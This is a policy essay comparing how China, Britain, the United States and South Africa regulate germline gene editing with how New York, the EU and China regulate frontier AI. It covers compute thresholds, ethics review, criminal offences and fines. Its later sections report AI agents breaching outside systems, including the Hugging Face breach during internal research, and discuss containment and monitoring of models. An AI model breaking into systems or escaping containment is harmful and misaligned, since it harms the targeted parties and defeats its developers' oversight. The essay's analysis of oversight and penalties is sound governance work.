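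The European Union's AI Act focuses on models instead of companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than a set amount of computing power. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, and it must publish a list of all models classified this way or presumed to pose such a risk.

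### Thresholds set by computing power

Both laws measure a model's size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the EU and ten times that, 10²⁶, in New York.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the figure is to multiply the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU's threshold and just under New York's. The New York State Senate's text of the Act also counts any later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and enough of it would push this model over New York's threshold.

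Legislators had good reasons to choose compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that for several years more compute reliably produced more capable models. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators can track. Only rich companies can afford such runs, so a high threshold exempts everyone else from the paperwork. A company can also calculate how much compute it will use before it starts training.

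Compute could even help officials find undeclared work, which is the weakness of the genome-editing registry. An embryologist can edit embryos with inexpensive tools in an ordinary laboratory, while a developer training a very large model needs a data centre that is hard to hide. In principle, officials could compare the list of registered developers with records of who has enough chips to train such a model.

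On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures that weaken the case for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that many of the models used far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to count operations much as New York does.

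Anthropic will probably still have to register, since one model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, guesses that the largest Claude models used more than 10²⁶ operations. But any Claude model below the line is not a "frontier model" under New York's law, whatever it can do, so Anthropic would not have to publish the safety information that the Act requires when a company releases a frontier model. It publishes such reports voluntarily. A rich company that kept all its models below the line would not have to register.

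The problem will get worse if training continues to become more efficient. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 roughly tripled what developers can get from the same amount of compute. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take about 10²⁶, and New York's law covers only models that take more than 10²⁶. Efficiency also makes it harder to catch undeclared work by tracking chips, because a secret project would need fewer of them. This was the main worry in backslashN's post.

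Caputo had predicted trouble for compute thresholds, partly for a different reason. In early 2025, pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, seemed to be running out of good data, and companies were turning to "reasoning" models that do more computation when they answer. Reasoning models did become important, but pretraining did not stall. Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that one measure of pretraining progress at OpenAI has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

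The obvious fix is a lower threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations probably still covers many of the Claude models that fall below New York's, though Anthropic has not published a figure for each one. When a 10²⁵ threshold was proposed in the American debate over a federal law, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would burden small developers and so help the big laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests that the gap is much smaller, at least for most Claude models. His concern about small developers is harder to dismiss, because if legislators keep lowering the threshold to match gains in efficiency, they will cover more and more companies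 that are far from the frontier.

Another option is to replace compute with a measure of what a model has learned. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss had drawbacks as a limit, because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3.

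Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the development work AI is doing. These are closer to what regulators care about, but they are slower. Most of them also can't be made until the model exists, and by then a registry meant to give early warning has lost much of its value. The EU's arrangement seems the better compromise because it combines a crude compute threshold that a company can check in advance with a power to add models that fall below it.

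### Models that nobody outside has used

Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The existing and proposed lists would treat such a model as follows.

| List or filing | What it covers | Would an unreleased model appear? | Open to the public? |
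|---|---|---|---|
| New York's register | Companies | No | Yes |
| New York's transparency reports | Models at release | No | Yes |
| New York's internal-use summaries | Risks from models used inside a company | Perhaps, if above 10²⁶ | No |
| EU notifications | Models above 10²⁵ | Perhaps, if bound for the EU market | The resulting list is |
| Proposed federal registry | Companies | No | Yes |

The federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, includes a registry. The LessWrong analysis *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes it as the first federal registry for large developers, which would have to disclose who ultimately owns them. Like New York's registry, it would show who is working at the frontier but not what they have built.

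In Europe, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before a model is finished, so the Commission might learn of a model that a company intends to release. But the AI Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market, so a company that intended to keep a model for its own researchers would have a good argument that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

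New York comes closest to covering internal models. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The Act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, and officials must restrict who can read them. A description of what an unreleased model can do might help rivals or attackers, so there are sensible reasons for this secrecy. But it also means that no reporter could come across a dangerous project in these files, as Regalado did in the Chinese registry. Oversight therefore depends on a new office reading the summaries carefully and being able to tell whether they are true. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues for this kind of checking in California, where the law also relies on companies to describe their own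 risks.

AI models can cause harm before companies release them. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, quotes OpenAI as saying that the models behind the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face included "an even more capable pre-release model". The equivalent in gene editing would be harm from the laboratory stage, which WHO's registry still leaves out.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what is going on inside AI laboratories. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Evaluators working inside a company could find things it had left out of its filings, which no registry can do. But Anthropic is offering this access voluntarily, and none of the registration rules in New York or the EU would oblige another developer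 to offer it.

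## Ethics review before research begins

Unlike a registry, which only records research, an ethics committee must approve a study before it starts and can refuse or demand changes. China already required this in 2018, and He Jiankui used a certificate that investigators later called fake to meet the requirement. The government spent the next seven years rebuilding the system. Several of the new rules also cover AI research, although no AI scandal had prompted them.

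### China's rules since 2018

China's first proposal was the strictest. In 2019 the National Health Commission, the country's health ministry, published draft rules that sorted clinical research on new biomedical technologies by risk. The draft, reproduced in Qinghai Health Commission's *生物医学新技术临床应用管理条例*, left low- and medium-risk studies to provincial authorities. Gene editing counted as high-risk (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022, *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*), so a team would have needed the ministry's permission before starting. According to *Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"* (Wang, Shang and Zhang, 2022), researchers previously only had to file their plans with the authorities.

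The final version came six years after the draft. In the meantime, the legislature revised the general law on science. The revised law, published in English by China Daily as *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), requires universities, research institutes and companies to review the ethics of their work, and it bans research that violates scientific ethics. Officials can recover public grants and temporarily bar serious offenders from publicly funded projects and research permits, but privately funded teams have less to lose from these penalties.

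In March 2022 the general offices of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a joint policy document, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. It called for ethics committees in the life sciences, medicine and AI, and for a list of high-risk research that scientists would have to register and outside experts would have to check.

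Two sets of binding measures followed in 2023. The first, the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), covers life science and medical research on people. It applies to hospitals, universities, research institutes "and others" (等), so it is unclear whether companies are covered. Interesse reports in *China's New Ethical Guidelines for Human Genome Editing Research* that critics saw private research organisations as a gap. The second, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in force since December 2023, closed much of that gap on paper by explicitly naming companies.

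In July 2024 a subcommittee of the national ethics committee added a guideline on genome editing. Wang (2024), in *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing*, quotes the guideline's main point, that any clinical research on germline editing is currently "irresponsible and not permitted". Under the guideline, officials might consider such research once scientists have dealt with safety and there is broad consensus. The 2015 international summit had set much the same conditions.

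The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), the final version of the 2019 draft, took effect on 1 May 2026. Because the State Council is China's cabinet, the regulation outranks the ministry rules that He Jiankui broke. It counts implanting an edited embryo as clinical research. It bars clinical research that other state rules expressly prohibit or that raises serious ethical problems, with heavy fines for violations, though it doesn't ban germline editing by name. The 2024 guideline had no penalties of its own, but a hospital that ignores it now risks punishment under the regulation.

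For research that is allowed, the State Council dropped the main idea of the 2019 draft. A hospital's own committees approve the study, and the hospital files it with the ministry within five working days. The ministry can have experts evaluate a filed study and must stop it if they find major risks, but the regulation sets no deadline for the evaluation and doesn't make the hospital wait for the result. The hospital needs ministry approval only when it wants to turn the technique into ordinary treatment. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that in April the ministry drafted detailed rules for that stage, partly to stop institutions profiting from experimental treatments.

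The government probably gave up prior approval to avoid slowing down biomedicine, since the regulation also aims to promote innovation. The change makes little difference to embryo editing, which China bans anyway, but it matters more for the next controversial technique. If no rule covers that technique yet, a hospital committee will decide whether its ethical problems are serious enough to rule it out, and the first patients could receive it before the central government has reviewed it.

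### An embryo study under the new rules

Suppose a scientist at a private company in China, funded by a rich investor, wants to repeat He Jiankui's experiment. The work starts in the laboratory, and the written plan includes no pregnancy. The science ministry's 2023 measures require the company to have an ethics committee of at least seven people, including experts in fields such as ethics and law and members from other organisations. Five must attend the meeting and two-thirds of those present must agree, so four votes can be enough.

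Altering the DNA of human embryos is one of seven sensitive kinds of research on a list that requires a second review. A provincial department or national ministry appoints at least five outside experts, none from the company's committee, and two-thirds of them must approve the project. The company must register the project on a national platform, and its committee should check the work at least every six months. The second review addresses a complaint by Peng and colleagues that it was unreasonable to expect local committees to settle major ethical questions alone. But the experts mainly judge whether the first committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. They can question the scientists, but the measures don't require them to visit the laboratory.

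An honest scientist could not go beyond this point. To start a pregnancy, the scientist would need a top-grade hospital, a project leader who is a senior physician working mainly at that hospital, and approval from two hospital committees, one scientific and one ethical. Both committees would have to refuse because the research is forbidden.

The simplest way for a dishonest scientist to evade review is to obtain real approval for laboratory work and then secretly transfer the embryos at a fertility clinic. A transfer takes place within days of fertilisation, so a check every six months could easily miss it. The State Council regulation requires a hospital to tell any partner that supplies cells or recruits participants what the study is for and whether it is on file. He Jiankui's partners would have benefited from such a rule, since some of their staff didn't know what they were helping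 with, but someone running a secret trial would break it.

Forging an approval has become harder. The health ministry must publish the clinical studies it has on file, so a clinic that receives a certificate can look up the study and would have reason to refuse if it isn't listed. This helps only if clinics routinely check. The science ministry's measures also list forged approval as a violation, though they leave the punishment to other laws.

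A weak committee could still approve the laboratory stage with little scrutiny. The company appoints the committee's members and pays for its work. The measures require members with a conflict of interest to step aside, but the company is the first to investigate any violation. Private funding makes this worse because no public funder monitors the project. A hospital must show the ministry where a clinical study's money comes from, but researchers running a study in secret would not file that information. According to Borham and colleagues, traditional ethics committees lack the capacity to oversee privately funded or multinational gene editing. The scientist could also avoid the regulation by leaving China, since it applies only to research there.

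The best defence against a researcher determined to lie may be someone who knows the truth and reports it. In July 2024 Shi Jiayou, a law professor at Renmin University, told China Daily that the country needed a whistleblowing mechanism. The 2026 regulation includes one, so anyone in China who learns of a plan like He Jiankui's now has somewhere to report it. Health departments must publish an email address and telephone number for reports, keep the informant's identity confidential and pay a reward if the report proves true.

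### South Africa's withdrawn guidelines

South Africa moved the other way in 2024, when its National Health Research Ethics Council issued guidelines in which it set out a regulated route for research on heritable genome editing and anticipated that clinical use might follow. Academic critics objected that the council was contemplating the birth of children with edited genomes. The council revoked the guidelines in July 2025.

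Borham and colleagues blame the procedure. They argue that the council left a strong set of rules politically vulnerable by consulting only research ethics committees, and not the public or the wider scientific community. Their argument is only half convincing, because the critics disliked the content of the rules, and a wider consultation would probably have produced the same objection earlier. It might have persuaded the council to drop the passages on clinical use or defend them better, but it wouldn't have ended the disagreement.

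The two countries' 2024 texts differ less in principle than the reaction suggests, because the Chinese guideline also leaves open the possibility of future clinical research. In practice, a Chinese committee has to refuse an application today, while a South African committee working under the 2024 guidelines would have had a procedure to follow. Following that procedure carefully could have led towards a birth, because careful review does not protect against a rule that permits the wrong thing.

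### How the rules came to cover AI

China's response to the gene-edited babies reached AI through rules that apply to all scientific fields. Wang's China Daily article lists two of them, the 2021 law and the 2022 policy document, among the measures that tightened oversight after He Jiankui's experiment. The scandal was not the only cause, since the 2022 document never mentions it and instead cites rapid innovation that had outpaced the existing system. But the scandal did contribute at least partly to the review procedure that now applies to Chinese AI companies, where it serves to anticipate problems rather than respond to a past incident.

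The 2023 measures of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology settle whether AI research needs review. Any research that may pose ethical risks to life and health, public order or sustainable development falls within them, even if it involves no human participants. Organisations that work on AI in ethically sensitive areas must have a committee. It has to consider, among other things, whether people can control the algorithms and whether there is a plan for emergencies. Three of the seven entries on the list for outside review concern AI:

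- systems that merge people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued separate measures for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full translation. The list for outside review repeats the same three entries almost word for word, so no further kinds of AI research go to outside experts. The new measures mostly add detail about how to do the review. The committee must include AI specialists. An applicant has to describe the algorithms, data sources and test methods, assess the risks and submit an emergency plan. The committee judges the project on its social benefit, fairness, controllability, transparency,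 traceability and protection of privacy, and should decide within 30 days.

The measures also create service centres that can review projects for organisations without a suitable committee. The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, an earlier draft, proposed letting organisations outsource the work. Outsourcing could help small companies, for which a committee of seven is a burden.

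Geopolitechs compares the result to the regulation of medicines. The AI rules are weaker than that comparison suggests, because a drug company needs a public regulator's permission to sell a drug, while an AI company usually needs only the permission of its own committee. A system may also be exempt from the outside expert review if officials already register or approve it under the rules on generative AI or recommendation algorithms, and ethics is part of that process. Many public chatbots could qualify for this exemption.

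The measures have gaps when a company runs a dangerous experiment internally. Suppose a Chinese company wants to test whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks when engineers switch off its safeguards. The company's committee should review the plan, and the questions about control, monitoring and emergencies are the right ones. But the experiment goes to outside experts only if someone decides that a hacking model counts as a "decision-making system" for situations involving safety risks. The list does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that help build their successors.

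The Chinese government seems to have had more ordinary harms in mind. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) emphasises well-being, fairness and controllability. A month later the industry ministry launched a pilot programme, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes a six-month cycle that should produce standards, technical tools and databases of risk cases. These would be useful, but they are groundwork for a working system, and it is too early to know whether the committees ever refuse anything important.

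### Self-review in the United States and Europe

Western research ethics committees cover much less of this work, because their job is to protect study participants. The common American policy of 1991, since revised, defines a human subject roughly as a living person with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they use. Engineers who train a model on public text, or test whether it can hack a server, usually have no human subjects. Under the policy, committees also should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. If volunteers used a chatbot to plan an imaginary biological attack, a committee would consider the risks to the volunteers but could disregard the danger to everyone else.

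Some funders ask wider questions. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI has required researchers to discuss their projects' risks to society with a panel before it releases a grant, and the European Union's main research programme asks applicants about the ethics of AI. Both funders have leverage only over researchers who want their money, and the largest AI developers pay for their own research.

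Instead, the developers review themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, and the frameworks work in broadly the same way. The company picks a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the levels of ability that would make a model dangerous. Staff test the model against these levels, and the company promises to strengthen its safeguards before going further if the model reaches one. Outside testers sometimes take part, but the company's executives or board make the decisions.

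Internal review draws on the people who understand a new model best, and a published framework lets outsiders hold the company to its commitments. But the reviewers work for the company they are reviewing and often own shares in it. These ties are normal in AI, though they are closer than the one that was considered scandalous in the He Jiankui case, where the chair of the ethics committee had been a director of the applicant's company.

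| Activity | Reviewer in China | Reviewer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how a chatbot affects volunteers | Organisation's committee | Research ethics committee, if the funder or university requires it |
| Building a system that can steer public opinion | Organisation's committee, then outside experts unless exempt | Developer |
| Training a larger general-purpose model | Organisation's committee, if there is an ethical risk | Developer |
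| Testing an unreleased model's hacking ability | Organisation's committee; outside experts only on a broad reading of the list | Developer |

Safety frameworks, and many proposals to improve them, also concentrate on the decision to release a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. That is sensible, but testing can itself be dangerous. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during internal research.

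### Proposals for independent review

The better precedent for AI is the biosafety committee. American institutions that receive federal money for genetic engineering must have one, with at least two members from outside the institution. The committee asks whether an experiment could harm the staff or the surrounding community, and how the laboratory will contain the hazard. An AI version would check whether a model under test can reach the internet, which safeguards engineers have switched off, who is monitoring the test and what would make them stop it. Developers could set up these committees now, and a law could require them.

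A second proposal is to send the most dangerous experiments to a public panel, as China does with embryo research. The list of experiments would have to be short and specific. It might include hacking tests on models without safeguards, work on biological weapons, and experiments in which models train other models with little supervision. The company would review everything else. The panel would add a check by people the company hadn't chosen, which matters most when a mistake could harm outsiders.

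There may not be enough qualified reviewers, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. When Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, they found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. A short list reduces the problem, because a panel that reviews a few dozen plans a year doesn't need hundreds of experts. Government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute already employ some experts. China's service centres are another way to share scarce reviewers, although a centre that reviews for many companies could miss the same problems at all of them.

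Secrecy is a harder problem in AI than in medicine, since a full application could help rivals or attackers. The usual solution is to bind reviewers to confidentiality, as the Chinese measures do, and this works well enough for defence contractors and drug regulators. But it also shuts out reporters, as with New York's internal-use summaries. A panel could partly make up for this by publishing how many plans it refused and for what kinds of reasons, without describing the methods.

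Ethics review can also be too slow for AI research. Under the Chinese rules, an AI project on the list could wait 30 days for its committee and another 30 for the outside experts. AI researchers may run many experiments in a day, and some of the riskiest are safety tests, so a delay could keep a company from learning what its model can do. The sensible solution is to approve a type of experiment and the conditions for it, such as isolation from the internet and a rule for stopping, and let researchers work freely within them. Urgent cases can have a faster review, for which the Chinese measures allow 72 hours.

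Conditions approved in advance may become outdated as a model changes. China conducts follow-up checks on listed projects about every six months. Anthropic's three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026 would all fit between two such checks. An AI panel would therefore need to tie its approval to the model's capabilities and require a new review when a test shows a large jump in them.

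Reviewers may also come to share the interests of those they review. Outside experts may hope for a job at the company, and service centres may want its next commission. The Chinese rules partly address this by forbidding a service centre to carry out both the first and second reviews of the same project. But provincial authorities organise many of the outside reviews, and the pilot programme begins in regions that host national zones for promoting AI. Officials there have good reasons to want local companies to succeed. It would be safer for a national body to choose the reviewers and pay them from a levy on all large developers, so that no company could reward a lenient reviewer with more work.

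## Criminal penalties and fines

An ethics committee can refuse a study, but only a court or a regulator can punish a researcher who goes ahead anyway. On 30 December 2019, a district court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about US$430,000. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) reported that the court also convicted Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, who worked at medical institutes in Guangdong. Zhang received two years in prison and Qin a suspended sentence of 18 months. Liu gives Zhang's fine as 1 million yuan and Qin's as 500,000 yuan. All three had pleaded guilty.

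Prosecutors charged He Jiankui and his colleagues with illegal medical practice because no Chinese law specifically covered what they had done. Article 336 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) sets three sentencing bands for practising medicine without a qualification: up to three years if "the circumstances are serious", three to ten years if a patient suffers serious harm, and at least ten if a patient dies. He Jiankui received three years, the maximum in the lowest band. Prosecutors probably could not have proved serious harm, because the risks to the children lay mostly in the future.

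In The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*, Lei Ruipeng and Qiu Renzong call it "ridiculous" to reduce the He Jiankui scandal to a case of unlicensed medicine, but they accept that the court had no better charge. The charge applied because a clinical trial counts as medical activity and none of the three defendants had a licence. Lei and Qiu praise the judges for also blaming the men for using an unproven technique on embryos and crossing an ethical line, though neither was a crime. They complain that the court published no explanation, which left the public to rely on Xinhua. They also report that He paid each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, to keep the trial secret, which in their view made the couples' consent invalid.

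Their objection matters because a conviction for lacking a licence gives little warning to fertility doctors, who have one. Officials did add penalties that fitted the conduct better. The health ministry banned all three men from assisted reproduction for life, and the science ministry barred them from public research funding.

### The offence China added

The National People's Congress' *Amendment XI to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) created a specific crime. The verdict came 13 months after the first news reports, and the legislature passed the amendment 12 months later, on 26 December 2020. It took effect on 1 March 2021, 27 months after the first reports.

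The new article, which follows Article 336, punishes anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo into a person. The penalty is a fine and up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, or three to seven years if they are "especially serious". Xinhua presented the provision as a biosecurity measure in *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020).

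The amendment would not necessarily have lengthened He Jiankui's three-year sentence, since three years is also the maximum in its lower sentencing band. Its main change is that people can be convicted whether or not they hold a medical licence.

The article does not cover anything that happens before implantation. Scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory, which the legislature presumably intended. But a team could deceive couples and forge its ethics approval, and would not commit this crime until someone transferred an embryo. A scientist like He Jiankui would normally need a fertility doctor to do the transfer, so prosecutors might have to rely on the general rules about accomplices to convict the scientist. They would also need another law to prosecute a company that paid for the work. The next article in the code, on animal and plant diseases, fines organisations and punishes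 the people in charge of them, but the embryo article has no such clause.

The article also does not define "serious". Ye points out in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos* that it is hard to tell what the law is meant to protect, because the legislature explained the offence only briefly and no other country had dealt with such a case. The law's purpose could affect the sentence, since the birth of a healthy child makes the crime less serious if the law protects the child's health, but hardly matters if it protects the human gene pool.

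The Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, had already set more general limits. Article 1009, which *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* quotes, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow state rules and not to endanger health, offend morals or harm the public interest. According to Peng and colleagues, researchers who breach it violate personal rights and can be liable in civil court.

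### Britain and the United States

Britain had a specific ban long before the scandal. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, fertility clinics and embryo researchers need a licence, and working without one can bring two years in prison. Some acts are crimes even with a licence. Placing any embryo other than a "permitted embryo" in a woman can bring up to ten years. The part of the law headed *Activities governed by the Act* excludes embryos with altered DNA from this category, along with those made from altered eggs or sperm. The Chinese article mentions only gene-edited embryos, so a defendant in China might argue that editing the sperm beforehand was legal.

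The British law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give false information on an important point in a licence application. The applicant can go to prison for two years, even if the clinic never treats a patient. A licence holder who took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence has a defence, and prosecutions in England and Wales require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

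Parliament's current wording on permitted embryos took effect in October 2009, three years before biologists adapted CRISPR for gene editing and nine years before He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Legislators could write it that early because they were already regulating fertility clinics and could describe the forbidden act without knowing which tool someone would use.

The United States blocks the same act through its budget. A clinical trial of an edited embryo requires an application to the FDA, and a trial can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. A clause in the agency's annual funding law bars it from spending money on receiving such applications and prevents any from taking effect, so the 30 days never begin. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, Section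 734 of a funding bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026.

This closes a legal route with little effort, but it depends on Congress renewing the clause every year. It does not stop a clinic that never applies, although running such a trial without permission would break federal drug law. In Biopolitical Times' *Reactions to Jail Sentences for “CRISPR Babies” Scientists, and What Comes Next*, the bioethicist Josephine Johnston calls the American arrangement "somewhat circuitous". It could not work for AI at present, because American developers do not have to submit licence applications that an agency could refuse to consider.

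### Why a criminal ban suits embryo implantation

Implanting an embryo is a single physical step, so judges can decide whether a doctor did it without estimating how dangerous it was. A birth also leaves unusually good evidence, because a test of the child's DNA can reveal the edit years later. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, warns that evidence about gene editing is hard to collect because the experiments are so specialised, which is a fair worry about laboratory work.

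It is also clear whom to prosecute, namely whoever planned the pregnancy and whoever transferred the embryo. Hardly anyone loses from the ban, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Clinics therefore have no large legitimate business to defend, and legislators could threaten prison without worrying much about stopping useful medicine.

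A ban can still fail to deter someone who values fame more than freedom. The gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov compared potential imitators to Herostratus, who burned down the Temple of Artemis to be remembered. But most scientists have careers to lose, and in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, Wei Wensheng of Peking University said the prison sentences were "definitely a deterrent" in China.

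### The search for an equivalent step in AI

A criminal ban on dangerous AI research would need to prohibit an act that is about as easy to recognise as implanting an embryo, and none of the obvious candidates is that easy to recognise.

| Act | Who could detect it? | Who is responsible? | Legitimate demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanting an edited embryo | Clinic staff; later, anyone who tests the child | The doctor and the organiser | Almost none |
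| Training a model above a danger level | Testers, usually afterwards | A large team | Very high |
| Testing a model with safeguards off | Staff with access to the logs | Whoever approved the test | High, for safety research |
| Failing to contain a model | Often the victim first | Often unclear | None |
| Lying to a regulator about a model | Anyone who can check the facts | Whoever signed | None |

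Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a ban on training above a danger level, which seems closest to the embryo ban, would punish unlucky developers along with reckless ones. A compute threshold would be clearer, but it could miss frontier models, as New York's does. Legislators could instead make it a crime to continue training after a test has shown that a model crossed a written danger level. That would be fairer because the developer would know the model had crossed it. But it would also give companies a reason not to run the test, so the law would have to require testing.

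Testing with safeguards off is easier to identify, since engineers have to change something and somebody usually approves it. But safety researchers need to do it. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of one, and testers can't measure that ability while it keeps refusing. A general ban would leave companies and governments knowing less about what models can do.

"Safeguards" can also mean the systems that monitor a model and keep it off the internet. Developers rarely have a good reason to switch these off during a dangerous test. The workplace safety rules in Amendment XI, the law that banned implanting edited embryos, offer a useful precedent. They set a prison term of up to a year for people who break safety rules by disabling monitoring or alarms, defying an order to stop work, or doing certain hazardous work without permission. Prosecutors must show a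 real danger of a serious accident, but they can bring charges before one happens.

That offence was written for places such as mines and building sites, and it relies on detailed safety rules that already exist there. An AI version would need similar rules first. Once a company had an approved plan for a dangerous experiment, it would be reasonable to prosecute a manager who knowingly ordered staff to disable the monitoring that the plan required.

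American hacking law is poorly suited to failures to contain an AI model, because these failures are usually unintended. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked lawyers and officials about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, after several AI agents had broken into outside systems. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised at the time. No employee at the companies had told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not be looking at a charge under the current law.

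Others think that is too generous to the companies. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face breach would "read like a criminal indictment" if readers replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argued that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it didn't know what its models might do.

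Kajunju's argument is persuasive for negligence but less so for the existing crime, because a company may know that its models sometimes break out without knowing that one is doing so today. A new offence could cover reckless failure to contain a model, but it would need a defence for companies that took proper precautions and reported the incident promptly. Without that defence, companies would have a reason to hide incidents. Johnson's interviewees also suggested civil lawsuits, and fines from the Federal Trade Commission for unfair business practices. Neither requires proof that anyone meant to commit a crime.

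Lying to a regulator may be the closest match to embryo implantation. A false statement is a single act by the person who signed it, and nobody has a legitimate need to make one. Britain's two-year sentence for false licence information shows how such an offence could work. The offence would also strengthen filings that outsiders can't check, such as New York's confidential summaries of internal risks. But it would not make honest companies careful, and they could still lose control of a model.

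### What a fine costs a large AI company

AI laws rely mostly on fines, and New York's are small. The state's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A $1 million fine would be about 0.006% of that.

The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter pace for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. But the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, and Anthropic is growing very fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and a year at that pace would make the maximum fine about $170 million.

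Suppose a company of Anthropic's size could save a week by skipping a containment check, and that both laws punished this. If the week was worth 1% of the company's weekly revenue, or about $13 million, a company that cared only about money would skip the check unless the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeded that amount.

| Maximum fine | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|
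| New York, first violation: $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU, at Anthropic's 2025 pace: $170 million | About 8% |
| EU, at Anthropic's 2026 pace: $2 billion | About 0.6% |

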